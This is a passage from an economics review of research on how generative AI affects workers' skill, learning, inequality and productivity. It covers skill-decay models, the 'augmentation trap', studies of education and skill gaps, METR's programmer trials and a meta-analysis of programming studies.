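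When AI help increases from zero to three units, skilled people produce more and unskilled people produce the same, but average output falls because far more people are now unskilled. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A study that compared equally skilled people with and without AI would find AI harmless or helpful at every skill level and would miss the fall in average output.

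In this case, the saved effort does not make up for the lost output. Average output minus the penalty for effort falls from 5.15 without AI to 4.27 with three units of help. When an unreliable AI lowered output in the earlier examples, the user was still better off because she valued her free time more than the lost output. Here people are worse off by their own standards because they did not consider how effort today would help them later.

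### What decides between gain and loss

Whether output falls depends on how sensitive learning is to effort. Aouad and colleagues consider what a little more AI help would do when people at one skill level are about to stop making any effort. It slows their learning, but it also raises the output of people one level up, which increases the advantage of being more skilled. If learning slows by a larger percentage than that advantage grows, and skill fades quickly enough, average output rises at first and then falls as AI approaches the point where they stop making an effort. If learning slows by a smaller percentage, output does not fall there.

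In the example, raising AI help from 2.99 to 3 cuts the learning rate from 0.11 to 0.10, or about 9%, but increases the skilled workers' output advantage by only about 0.1%. The condition for a loss is therefore easily met.

Slow learners can still become skilled if they rarely forget. If skill faded a hundred times more slowly in the example, 91% of people would still be skilled with three units of AI help, and average output would be 6.66, compared with 5.99 without AI. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect losses mainly in advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new Python library, and seldom in foundational skills that people hardly forget.

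Aouad and colleagues also prove that the loss can be almost total for some combinations of output curve and decay rate, and that it disappears if learning does not depend on effort. Neither result gives the size of the loss in any real job. To estimate that, a company would need to know how quickly its staff learn and forget, which companies seldom measure.

In the two-level example, AI stops unskilled people from learning enough to replace skilled ones, but it does not make skilled people forget any faster. An employer might therefore notice nothing wrong with its experienced staff and only later find that few of its juniors can take over from them. The example matches the developers, who failed to learn a new library, more closely than the doctors, who seem to have lost a skill they had.

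### The augmentation trap

People in this model lose skill because they don't think ahead. In Caosun and Aral's model, a decision-maker foresees the whole loss and may accept it anyway. S is the worker's skill, measured as what she produces in a given time without AI, and u is the share of her work that she does with AI. Her output over that time is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is her own contribution. In the second part, α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β is how much AI's contribution grows with the user's skill. People hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further use of AI is less valuable, and γ here represents that decline rather than a cost of effort.

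Her skill changes over time at the rate

κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

where S̄ is her full potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. The first term is what she learns from the work she does herself, and the second is what she forgets through the work she gives to AI. If u stays the same, her skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

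Take β = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and S̄ = 1, and suppose the worker is fully skilled when she gets AI with α = 1. She decides how much to use it, and output a year from now counts about 10% less to her than output today (δ = 0.1). When β = 1, her best choice is

u = [α − κS̄/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

For each unit of AI use, she gives up κS̄/(δ + κ) in future output, which here equals 0.75. She therefore uses AI for (1 − 0.75)/2 = 12.5% of her work.

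Her output immediately rises by 11%. Her skill then slowly falls to 0.875. Her output stays above its pre-AI level for almost seven years before settling 1.6% below it, so the early gains are worth more to her than the small permanent loss. With these numbers, any AI with α between 0.75 and 1.25 is worth adopting but lowers output in the long run. A less capable AI is not worth using, and a more capable one raises output permanently.

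This loss is a knowing trade-off, like taking a well-paid job with no prospects. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker would have been better off over her whole career if AI had never become available. She can't fall into this trap if she decides for herself whether to use AI and judges correctly, because she could always have chosen not to use it.

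She can fall into it if her manager decides. Caosun and Aral represent a manager who expects to stay about three years by a discount rate of 33% a year. Such a manager gives little weight to skill that the worker will need after he has left. The table applies this to the same example and values output over the worker's whole career at her own discount rate:

| Who decides | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Skill in the long run | Value to the worker |
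|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 10.16 |
| Manager | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9.97 |

The manager's choice gives him a larger early gain but leaves the worker slightly worse off than she would be without AI. In this example, the trap begins when AI use exceeds 25%, twice the level she would choose.

A trap can also arise when a manager and a worker are equally patient, if the worker's skill is valuable to her outside the firm. A software engineer in a city with many employers needs her coding ability to change jobs, but her current employer has no reason to protect it for that purpose. Caosun and Aral suggest paying managers partly according to how their staff's skills develop, to give managers a reason to think further ahead.

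The numbers in these examples are illustrative, not estimates from real workplaces. If κ were much higher, skill would both fade and return sooner. At κ = 0.3, a worker who stopped using AI would take about 2.3 years to regain half the skill she had lost.

### Does AI always displace practice?

Both models assume that people who use AI practise less and learn nothing from AI itself. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, AI help reduces effort, and only effort speeds up learning. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that AI builds skill, and that people who lose one skill may gain another. A programmer who writes less code, for example, might get better at designing systems or judging AI's work.

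The support agents' speed during outages conflicts with the assumption that an AI assistant only displaces practice, since that should have slowed their learning. The senior patent lawyers' better judgement also fits poorly with this assumption.

The result in the two-level example depends heavily on how much people learn from AI help. Suppose each unit of help teaches an unskilled person a third as much as a unit of her own effort. With three units of help, 52% of people would then be skilled instead of 9%, and average output would be 5.53, about the same as without AI. If AI taught her more than that, the same amount of help would raise average output instead of lowering it. Researchers have not measured this ratio in any workplace, so the models cannot predict whether a particular tool will raise or lower output.

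A machine can add practice instead of replacing it, as chess computers did. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, and players still had to find their own moves. An AI assistant that reviews a lawyer's draft is closer to a chess computer than one that writes the draft for her. Caosun and Aral therefore recommend having people work out their own answer before they see AI's, even though this takes somewhat longer.

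But good results from the first months may not last. Caosun and Aral point to research on earlier computer systems, which found that users checked a new system carefully at first and later accepted its output passively. Someone who learns from AI's suggestions in her first year may no longer read them closely by her third.

### Trials that follow workers for years

A trial would have to last much longer than three months to detect the kind of decline in skill that Caosun and Aral describe. In the worked example, the worker's skill is only 0.9% lower after three months, far too little to detect in a group of 133 lawyers. After two years it is 5.6% lower, but her output with AI is still about 5% above its old level, so a company that measured only output would conclude that AI was working well.

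Caosun and Aral propose that a firm randomly vary how much or in what way its staff use AI, and test everyone without AI at the start and every six months. The firm would need several hundred people, including many juniors, and should follow them for at least three years. One group would work without AI, one would use it freely and one would have to attempt each task before seeing AI's answer. The tests should cover both doing and reviewing the work, and good results should earn a bonus so that people try hard. Keeping a group without AI for three years would be difficult, since few firms would accept the lost output and some staff would use AI anyway. Randomly varying how much AI people may use would be easier to sustain.

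Companies could also use outages, or switch AI off for randomly chosen teams on a few days each quarter, to compare AI users with equally experienced staff who have never had AI. If long-term users fell further behind that group every year, displaced practice would be a problem. If they stayed level or ahead, including on rare and difficult tasks, both models would have to include a term for what people learn from AI. If only the people who attempted tasks before turning to AI kept up, the company would know that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it.

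Testing for the augmentation trap would also require varying managers' incentives. Caosun and Aral suggest giving some managers short-term bonuses and others rewards based on several years' results. Their model predicts that managers with short-term bonuses will have their staff use more AI and that those staff will lose more skill, but only in jobs where the long-run gains and losses from AI are close in size.

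## Whether AI narrows or widens gaps between people

AI helped new support agents and junior developers more than their experienced colleagues. But when patent lawyers worked without AI after using it for three months, only the experienced ones did clearly better. AI could therefore narrow the gap in how well people perform while they use it, but widen the gap in their underlying skills.

Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, point out that older machines sometimes evened out differences in physical strength by replacing human effort and sometimes amplified them. A forklift lifts the same load whoever drives it, but a heavier hammer helps only someone strong enough to swing it.

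### How far AI closed an education gap

Most studies that found a levelling effect compared people in the same occupation. Employers had already selected these people, so their education probably varied less than in the general population. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues studied wider differences in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment run outside companies. In late 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of a further course or had not started one. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half.

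Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to reply explaining what was going wrong and proposing a solution, and better answers could earn them up to about $18 in gift cards. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Afterwards, everyone answered a few questions about the same problem without AI.

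The table gives scores in standard deviations above the average of less educated people without AI:

| Measure | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score on the task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause of the problem, without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem, with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
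| Score on later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score on later questions, after using AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on the task, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. Only 13% of the less educated AI group and 21% of the more educated one came close to full marks, so the gap did not narrow merely because everyone reached the maximum score.

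To find out why a gap remained, Cruces and colleagues analysed the conversations with the assistant. More and less educated people both sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. But the more educated people gave more detailed instructions and planned the conversation better. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to paste the assistant's whole text into their answer, and more likely to combine it with their own writing. These differences may explain the remaining gap, but they are only correlations, and the gap is so small that it could be due to chance.

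Among people who had used AI, the less educated were again clearly behind the more educated on the later questions. The gap was somewhat smaller than among people who had never had AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that AI narrowed the gap while people were using it, but hardly any that it narrowed the gap in how well they did without it. The questions also came immediately after the task and covered the same problem, so they could not show whether anyone had become better at solving business problems.

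People's own effort seems to have mattered more for the later questions than for the task. Among AI users who asked for a lot of help, those who spent more time than the median user did no better on the task than those who spent less, but they scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. They chose how long to spend, though, so they may simply have been more careful.

### When stronger people gained more

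In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) gave AI to randomly chosen university students to help them prepare for one-on-one debates, and the most able students gained significantly more than the others. The trial lasted three days and involved 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?* Agrawal and colleagues add that AI helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments.

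Roldán-Monés suggests that able people gain more from AI in unpredictable exchanges, where nobody can simply copy an answer. A debater can memorise a clear opening speech written by AI, but she can't know exactly what her opponent will say. This explanation is plausible, though the trial was too small to measure the difference in gains precisely.

Small-business owners also have to act on AI's advice before it is worth anything. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser based on GPT-4 and followed them for five months. They found no significant effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with the adviser, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

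The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions people chose and how they carried them out. Suppose the adviser recommends lower prices and more advertising. An owner who knows that her customers care mostly about quality can ignore the advice on prices, while one who doesn't know this may cut her prices and lose money. The trial suggests that sensible-looking advice can harm someone who can't tell whether it suits her business.

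Studies of programmers have produced conflicting results. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers and early-career ones hardly benefited. In Microsoft's randomised trial, junior developers seemed to gain more, though the estimates were imprecise.

Stronger performers can also gain more because they use a tool more. In a 2026 study by Eames and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, high-achieving pupils learning mathematics with Khan Academy benefited more because they spent more time on the platform and mastered more skills. The study is about computer-assisted learning, not generative AI, but it shows that giving everyone the same tool can widen a gap even if nobody has to detect the tool's mistakes.

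### Skill with AI as a separate ability

People who are good at a subject may not be good at using AI to study it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan describe an experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT to study, while the others could use anything except language models. Everyone then took an exam and could bring one page of notes. The ChatGPT group earned 56% of the points on average, and the others earned 48%.

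Students with more of what Anand and Idan call "AI interaction competence" gained more from ChatGPT. This is the ability to write precise requests, check the answers and improve them through further questions. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not gain detectably more. Beginners with AI interaction competence gained the most, while beginners without it gained much less.

This result needs confirmation because the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured the ability. It lists the ability among the things students rated in themselves, but later states that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the comparison group and only nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which could also have distorted the results. The study had so few students that it could have missed a real difference by grades or prior knowledge.

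The same experiment suggests a way to reduce the gap. Some beginners in the ChatGPT group got a list of important topics and a suggested order for studying them. They earned 45% of the points, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help students with little AI skill the most. Both findings could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that beginners often don't know what to ask. Another group of beginners had to study for an extra hour a day and did no better.

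### Replacing skill or rewarding judgement

*Who Benefits from AI? (2024)* gives reasons why AI could narrow or widen gaps between people. People learn fastest when they know little, so feedback from AI should help beginners most. But to benefit from AI, people may need to know when to ask for help and how to judge the answer, and more skilled people may be better at both.

Suppose two people would score 4 and 6 out of 10 on a report without AI. If AI always writes a report worth 8 and both submit it, the weaker person gains 4 points, the stronger one gains 2, and the gap disappears. If AI's report is instead worth 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, and only the stronger person can tell which reports are good, the gap widens. The weaker person always submits AI's report and averages 4, the same as without AI. The stronger one submits it when it is good and her own when it is not, and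 averages 7, so the gap grows from 2 points to 3.

Several of the findings fit this distinction. The business task in Argentina, like Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, called for a text that AI could largely produce and that many people could not write well themselves. Consultants developing a shoe with GPT-4 also had tasks that suited the tool, and Cruces and colleagues report that those who started in the lower half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the upper half. The debaters and entrepreneurs had to do more of the work themselves. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Tranchero in which predictions from data led to more innovation at companies with deeper knowledge of their field.

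But in many tasks, AI both makes up for skills people lack and helps skilled people more because they use it better. In Argentina, AI supplied much of what less educated people lacked, though more educated people still used it slightly better. Aouad and colleagues describe a study by Yao Cui, Jiang and Li of a service that gave people AI assistance as they worked. The least skilled gained by following the AI and the most skilled by adapting how they worked, but people with medium experience did not benefit. If both effects operate at once, comparing only two groups, such as novices and experts, can miss what happens to people in between.

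The distinction is also easy to apply after the results are known. A programmer can accept a suggested line of code or examine it carefully, so researchers could not have used the distinction to predict confidently whether junior or senior developers would gain more. To test it properly, they would have to record their predictions in advance and then give the same people tasks of both kinds.

### How a population could split into two groups

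The studies above measured gains over minutes, days or months. Aouad and colleagues model what could happen over a longer period if people's skills also change. They add their three assumptions, about AI failures, changing skill and verification ability, to the basic model together.

Suppose there are three skill levels, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and output is p(x) = min(1, x), so a task is complete when total input reaches 1. When AI works, it can do the whole task (its proficiency is 1), but it works only half the time (q = 0.5). Each unit of effort lowers a person's payoff by γ = 0.7. People at the lowest level can't tell whether AI has failed, while those at the upper two always can. People move up a level at a yearly rate of 0.1 + e, where e is their average effort, and move down a level at a yearly rate of μ = 0.2.

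Without AI, everyone completes the task, and the least skilled have to work hardest and therefore learn fastest.

With AI, the least skilled people stop working because they can't tell when AI has failed. Their effort is useful only if it has, so each unit of effort adds 0.5 units of output on average, too little to be worth the effort. The others can tell when AI has failed, and they step in and finish the task themselves only when it has.

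| Skill | Effort without AI | Average effort with AI | Average output with AI | Long-run share without AI | Long-run share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 21% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 74% | 40% |

As in the earlier example with two skill levels, as many people move up as down in the long run. The number of people at one level, divided by the number at the level below, then equals

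(0.1 + e) / 0.2

where e is the effort of people at the lower level. Without AI, there are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as many people at the middle level as at the bottom, and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as many at the top as in the middle. With AI, there are only half as many in the middle as at the bottom (0.1/0.2), but still twice as many at the top as in the middle (0.4/0.2).

Aouad and colleagues call this skill polarisation, meaning that the long-run distribution of skill has at least two peaks with fewer people between them. Without AI, someone at the lowest level takes about 1.1 years on average to move up. With AI she takes ten, because she hardly learns anything. Someone at the middle level keeps practising on the tasks where AI fails, so she moves up after two and a half years on average, unless she slips down first.

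The least skilled accept this because AI raises their net benefit on each task from 0.44 to 0.6, and the model assumes they don't think ahead.

Aouad and colleagues compare skill polarisation to the Matthew effect, in which people with an early advantage keep adding to it. In this example, though, skilled people gain no skill from AI and practise less than they would without it. The share of people at the top falls from 74% to 40%. Skills still polarise because the least skilled lose far more of their practice.

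### What the split depends on

The split comes from differences in verification ability. If nobody in the example could tell when AI had failed, everybody would stop working, and the shares would be 57% at the bottom, 29% in the middle and 14% at the top. If everybody could tell, the shares would be 12%, 29% and 59%. Both distributions have only one peak, and Aouad and colleagues prove that this is always true in this version of their model when everyone has the same verification ability. Teaching the least skilled to recognise AI's mistakes would therefore improve their work at once and lead them to start practising again.

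The split also depends on how reliable the AI is. In the example, it appears only if AI works between 30% and about 83% of the time. Below that range, the least skilled people don't trust AI and do the task themselves. Above it, even people who can spot AI's failures seldom have anything to correct, so they get too little practice and most people end up at the lowest skill level. As AI improves, it could therefore create a split and later remove it by reducing almost everyone's skill.

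Theorem 3, the paper's general result, assumes that verification ability rises gradually with skill. It shows that if AI is proficient enough and certain conditions hold, some combination of skill levels and rate of forgetting will produce two peaks. One condition is that people become good enough at spotting failures before they are so skilled that the task takes them no effort. The theorem doesn't show that real occupations have such a combination of skill levels and forgetting.

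There is limited evidence on whether more skilled people are better at checking AI's output. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Allen and Choudhury in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. In the Texas experiment, however, the correlation between students' skill with AI and their score on the first exam was only 0.46. If some beginners are good at checking AI and some experts are bad at it, AI may change who is ahead without dividing people into a skilled and an unskilled group.

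The model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In it, AI multiplies what a person can already do, so skilled people gain more from it and use it more. They then practise less and lose more skill, and people who started behind can overtake them. The paper acknowledges that if AI is instead more useful to less skilled people, they will use it more and lose skill faster. The two models therefore differ on who will stop practising, which researchers can observe.

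### Why better AI might first narrow gaps and then widen them

Gaps between people can change even if nobody's skill does. Agrawal and colleagues model a worker who improves a piece of work in several rounds. AI helps her make each improvement, but she has to notice each opportunity to improve the work herself, which takes what they call "opportunity judgment".

For one choice of output and cost functions, the value of a worker's output minus the cost of her effort is

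G × (Bs + t/s)

where s is her skill at carrying out improvements and t is the quality of the AI. G is larger for people who notice more opportunities, and B depends on how much successful improvements are worth. The term t/s is the effort that AI saves her. It is larger for less skilled people, who would have needed more effort to do the same work. The formula holds as long as she still makes some effort.

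Let B = 1, and take two workers who notice equally many opportunities (G = 1) but have skills of 0.5 and 1. Without AI, their values are 0.5 and 1. With AI of quality 0.2, they are 0.9 and 1.2, so the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Now take two workers who both have a skill of 1, but one notices more opportunities (G = 2) than the other (G = 1). With the same AI, their values rise from 2 and 1 to 2.4 and 1.2, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.2.

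In a real workforce, people differ in both skill and judgement. If the differences in skill are large enough relative to those in judgement, better AI at first reduces overall inequality, which Agrawal and colleagues measure by the variance of these values. As the skill gaps close, further improvements in AI narrow them less, while the judgement gaps keep growing, so inequality eventually rises. If people differ only in judgement, better AI widens the gaps from the start.

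The answer also depends on how researchers measure inequality. In the second pair, the absolute gap grew, but one worker's value stayed twice the other's. Agrawal and colleagues show that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises.

They suggest that the levelling effect in many workplace studies belongs to the early phase, and that computers, which increased inequality, may already have reached the later one. This could explain why the two histories differ, but no study has yet followed the same workers through both phases with AI. The formula also may not predict pay. In this version of the model, better AI saves effort but doesn't make an improvement more likely to succeed, so wages would follow the same pattern only if employers rewarded people for the effort they saved, or if people used that effort to produce more.

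Agrawal and colleagues hold each person's skill and judgement fixed and ask what happens when the AI improves, whereas Aouad and colleagues' model of skill polarisation holds the AI fixed and lets people's skills change. In the first model, the gap in the value of people's work could widen as soon as a better AI comes out, and would return to its old size if everyone lost access. In the second, the split in skills takes years to develop, and taking the AI away would not undo it until people had practised enough to recover.

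### Trials that follow skill and judgement separately

None of the generative AI studies described here measured both people's skill and their ability to check AI answers beforehand and then followed them for years. A trial could do this with new employees in an occupation that uses AI heavily, such as accounting or programming. Everyone would first do some tasks without AI and then judge a set of AI answers, some of them wrong. The two scores would show how closely these abilities are correlated, which is only an assumption in the models.

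Researchers would then randomly vary AI use and regularly test everyone without AI, as in the trial that Caosun and Aral propose. In this study, the tests would be yearly. Researchers would also train a random half of the participants to find AI's mistakes, and record how much of the work people did themselves. Some tasks should have AI answers that people can use as they are, and others should require people to choose between AI's suggestions. If AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers by replacing skill, the gap should shrink mainly on tasks with ready-to-use answers. If the benefit depends on how well people can check AI's work, the training should raise weaker workers' results most on tasks that require a choice.

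The researchers would need to examine the whole distribution of scores, because the average can stay the same even if fewer people score near the middle. They would probably need thousands of participants to detect such a change. If Aouad and colleagues are right, AI users who can't spot its failures will do less of the work themselves and fall behind in the yearly tests, unless they get the training. If *Cognitive Debt* is right and AI is worth more to skilled people, the best performers will rely on it most and lose the most skill.

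Testing the prediction by Agrawal and colleagues requires a different comparison. When a better model comes out, a company could give it to a random half of its staff a few months early. If the prediction is right, gaps between people with better and worse judgement should widen in the work that half does with AI, while their scores without AI stay the same.

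## Whether the experiments measure current tools and typical users

A careful trial takes months to run and more months to publish, and by then many people have switched to better tools. The support agents, for example, used GPT-3, and the consultants used an early version of GPT-4. The people who take part in trials may also differ from those who use AI most. Both problems affect two trials of programmers by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems.

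### The slowdown of early 2025

In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw gap was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI group having slightly harder tasks by chance. Most of the 16 developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

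Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts who knew the design of the trial had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts who knew it had predicted 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the time they forecast for a task and the time it took. But after finishing a task with AI, they could only guess how long it would have taken without it.

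Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
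- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to compare many kinds of task or developer.

The programmer Simon Willison suggested another cause in a blog post on the paper by Becker and colleagues. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and he thinks such tools take much longer to master than people expect. The only developer with over 50 hours of experience with Cursor got faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, a possibility the trial could not test.

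### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
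| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include no change. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

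Withholding tasks can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take 1.8 hours each, and the other four would take half an hour each because an agent does most of the work. AI would then cut her total time from 20 hours to 12.8, a saving of 36%. But she dreads doing those four by hand, so she submits only the first six. The trial randomly assigns those six to be done with or without AI and finds a saving of 10%. Recruiting more developers like her would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 36%.

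Developers who refuse to take part bias the estimate in the same direction if they are the ones who gain most from AI. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the gain, although only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much this matters. Across all the published data, AI cut time by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled these high gainers, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large gain and does not offer this as a best guess. However, AI could also have helped more with the withheld tasks than with anything in the data, as it would have with the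 20-hour task.

Agents also made time harder to measure. If an agent works for an hour and the developer spends 45 minutes of it on something else, she could record the task as taking either 60 minutes or 15. Some developers also said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Its ideas for better trials all have drawbacks. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding their best ones, but the tasks might not resemble their ordinary work. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would have the same advantage, but more people would refuse to join. Paying developers more would help, but a trial gets more expensive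 as working by hand takes longer relative to working with AI.

Laboratory experiments have nearly the opposite problem. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, points out that these experiments give AI and a well-defined task to people who might never have chosen to use it. Outside the lab, personality, education and experience affect who uses AI, how much and how well. An experiment can therefore measure the benefit of use correctly but poorly predict what happens when a company just makes a tool available. This objection applies less to the field trials at Microsoft and other firms, where workers chose whether to use the tool.

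### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are cheap and quick enough to keep up with new tools, but they rely on people's own estimates of how AI affects their work, which developers got wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

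METR expected the answers about speed to be higher, because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose the four tasks that the agent sped up in the earlier example were charts that the developer would never have made by hand, each worth a third as much as one of her main tasks. She does the ten tasks 1.56 times as fast as she could without AI, but without AI she would have done only the six main tasks, in 12 hours. With AI, she spends 12.8 hours and produces the value of 7.3 main tasks, so the value of an hour's work rises by only about 15%. The trial's 10% figure was far too low as a measure of time saved, but it would be much closer to this gain in value per hour, which is what her employer cares about.

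Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both figures could be right because the two groups did different work, but people's recollections are weaker evidence than timed tasks.

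Some self-reports are still useful despite these problems. Respondents put their gain in value at 2 times in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year before, consistent with METR's impression that the tools had improved. A firm that asks the same people the same questions every few months could learn something about the direction of change, even if each answer were too high. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge their staff's output more soberly than the staff do.

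### What pooling the studies adds

No single trial covers programming as a whole. For *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers screened more than 8,000 papers on programming and pooled the 23 that met their conditions. They left out studies in which people only estimated their own productivity. The table gives the results in standard deviations:

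| Studies pooled | Effect of AI | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, all settings | 0.33 | Yes |
| Productivity, laboratory | 0.73 | Yes |
| Productivity, companies | 0.19 | No |
| Productivity, open-source projects | 0.01 | No |
| Learning, all studies | 0.14 | No |
| Learning, AI barred from the exam | −0.06 | No |
| Learning, AI allowed in the exam | 0.76 | Yes |

The average productivity effect is 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The effects differed so much between studies that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.25, so a company can't use the average to forecast its own gain.

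Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and nobody has to fit the code into an old project or wait for a colleague's review. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a task meant to be as complex as their usual work. AI cut the time by about 21%, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers warned that the result might not hold outside the laboratory, or for tools other than those Google's engineers had in the summer of 2024. The pool also provides only weak evidence of a gap between laboratory and workplace results, because only three of its productivity studies took place in companies and four in open-source projects.

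Maier and colleagues also recalculated the average as they added each study in order of publication, and it hardly changed as the models improved. They suggest that the gains may not depend mainly on how powerful the model is. But this test could easily miss an improvement. If the last four of the 16 productivity estimates had been 0.3 higher than the rest, the average would have risen by less than 0.1. The search ended in December 2025, and six of the 14 productivity studies used GitHub Copilot, so the pool provides little evidence about agents.

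The 0.14 for learning is an average of studies that let students use AI in the exam and studies that did not. If more of the studies had allowed AI, the average would have been much higher, though no student would have learned any more. The same caution applies to large figures from pooled classroom studies, such as the 0.7 that Fan cites for performance with ChatGPT. Unless the researchers separately report results from tests taken without AI, a school cannot tell how much of such an effect would remain in an exam without it.

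A pooled average at least depends less on any one study. When Maier and colleagues left out each productivity study in turn, the average stayed between 0.24 and 0.38. A well-known paper on a materials-science laboratory shows why this check is useful. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that an AI tool helped the most productive scientists most, and that their skill at judging the AI's suggestions explained nearly all of the difference. This finding fits theories that AI is more useful to people with better judgement. But in 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper and said it had no confidence in the data. The paper therefore can't be used as evidence for those theories, though they may still be right.

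### When AI changes the comparison group

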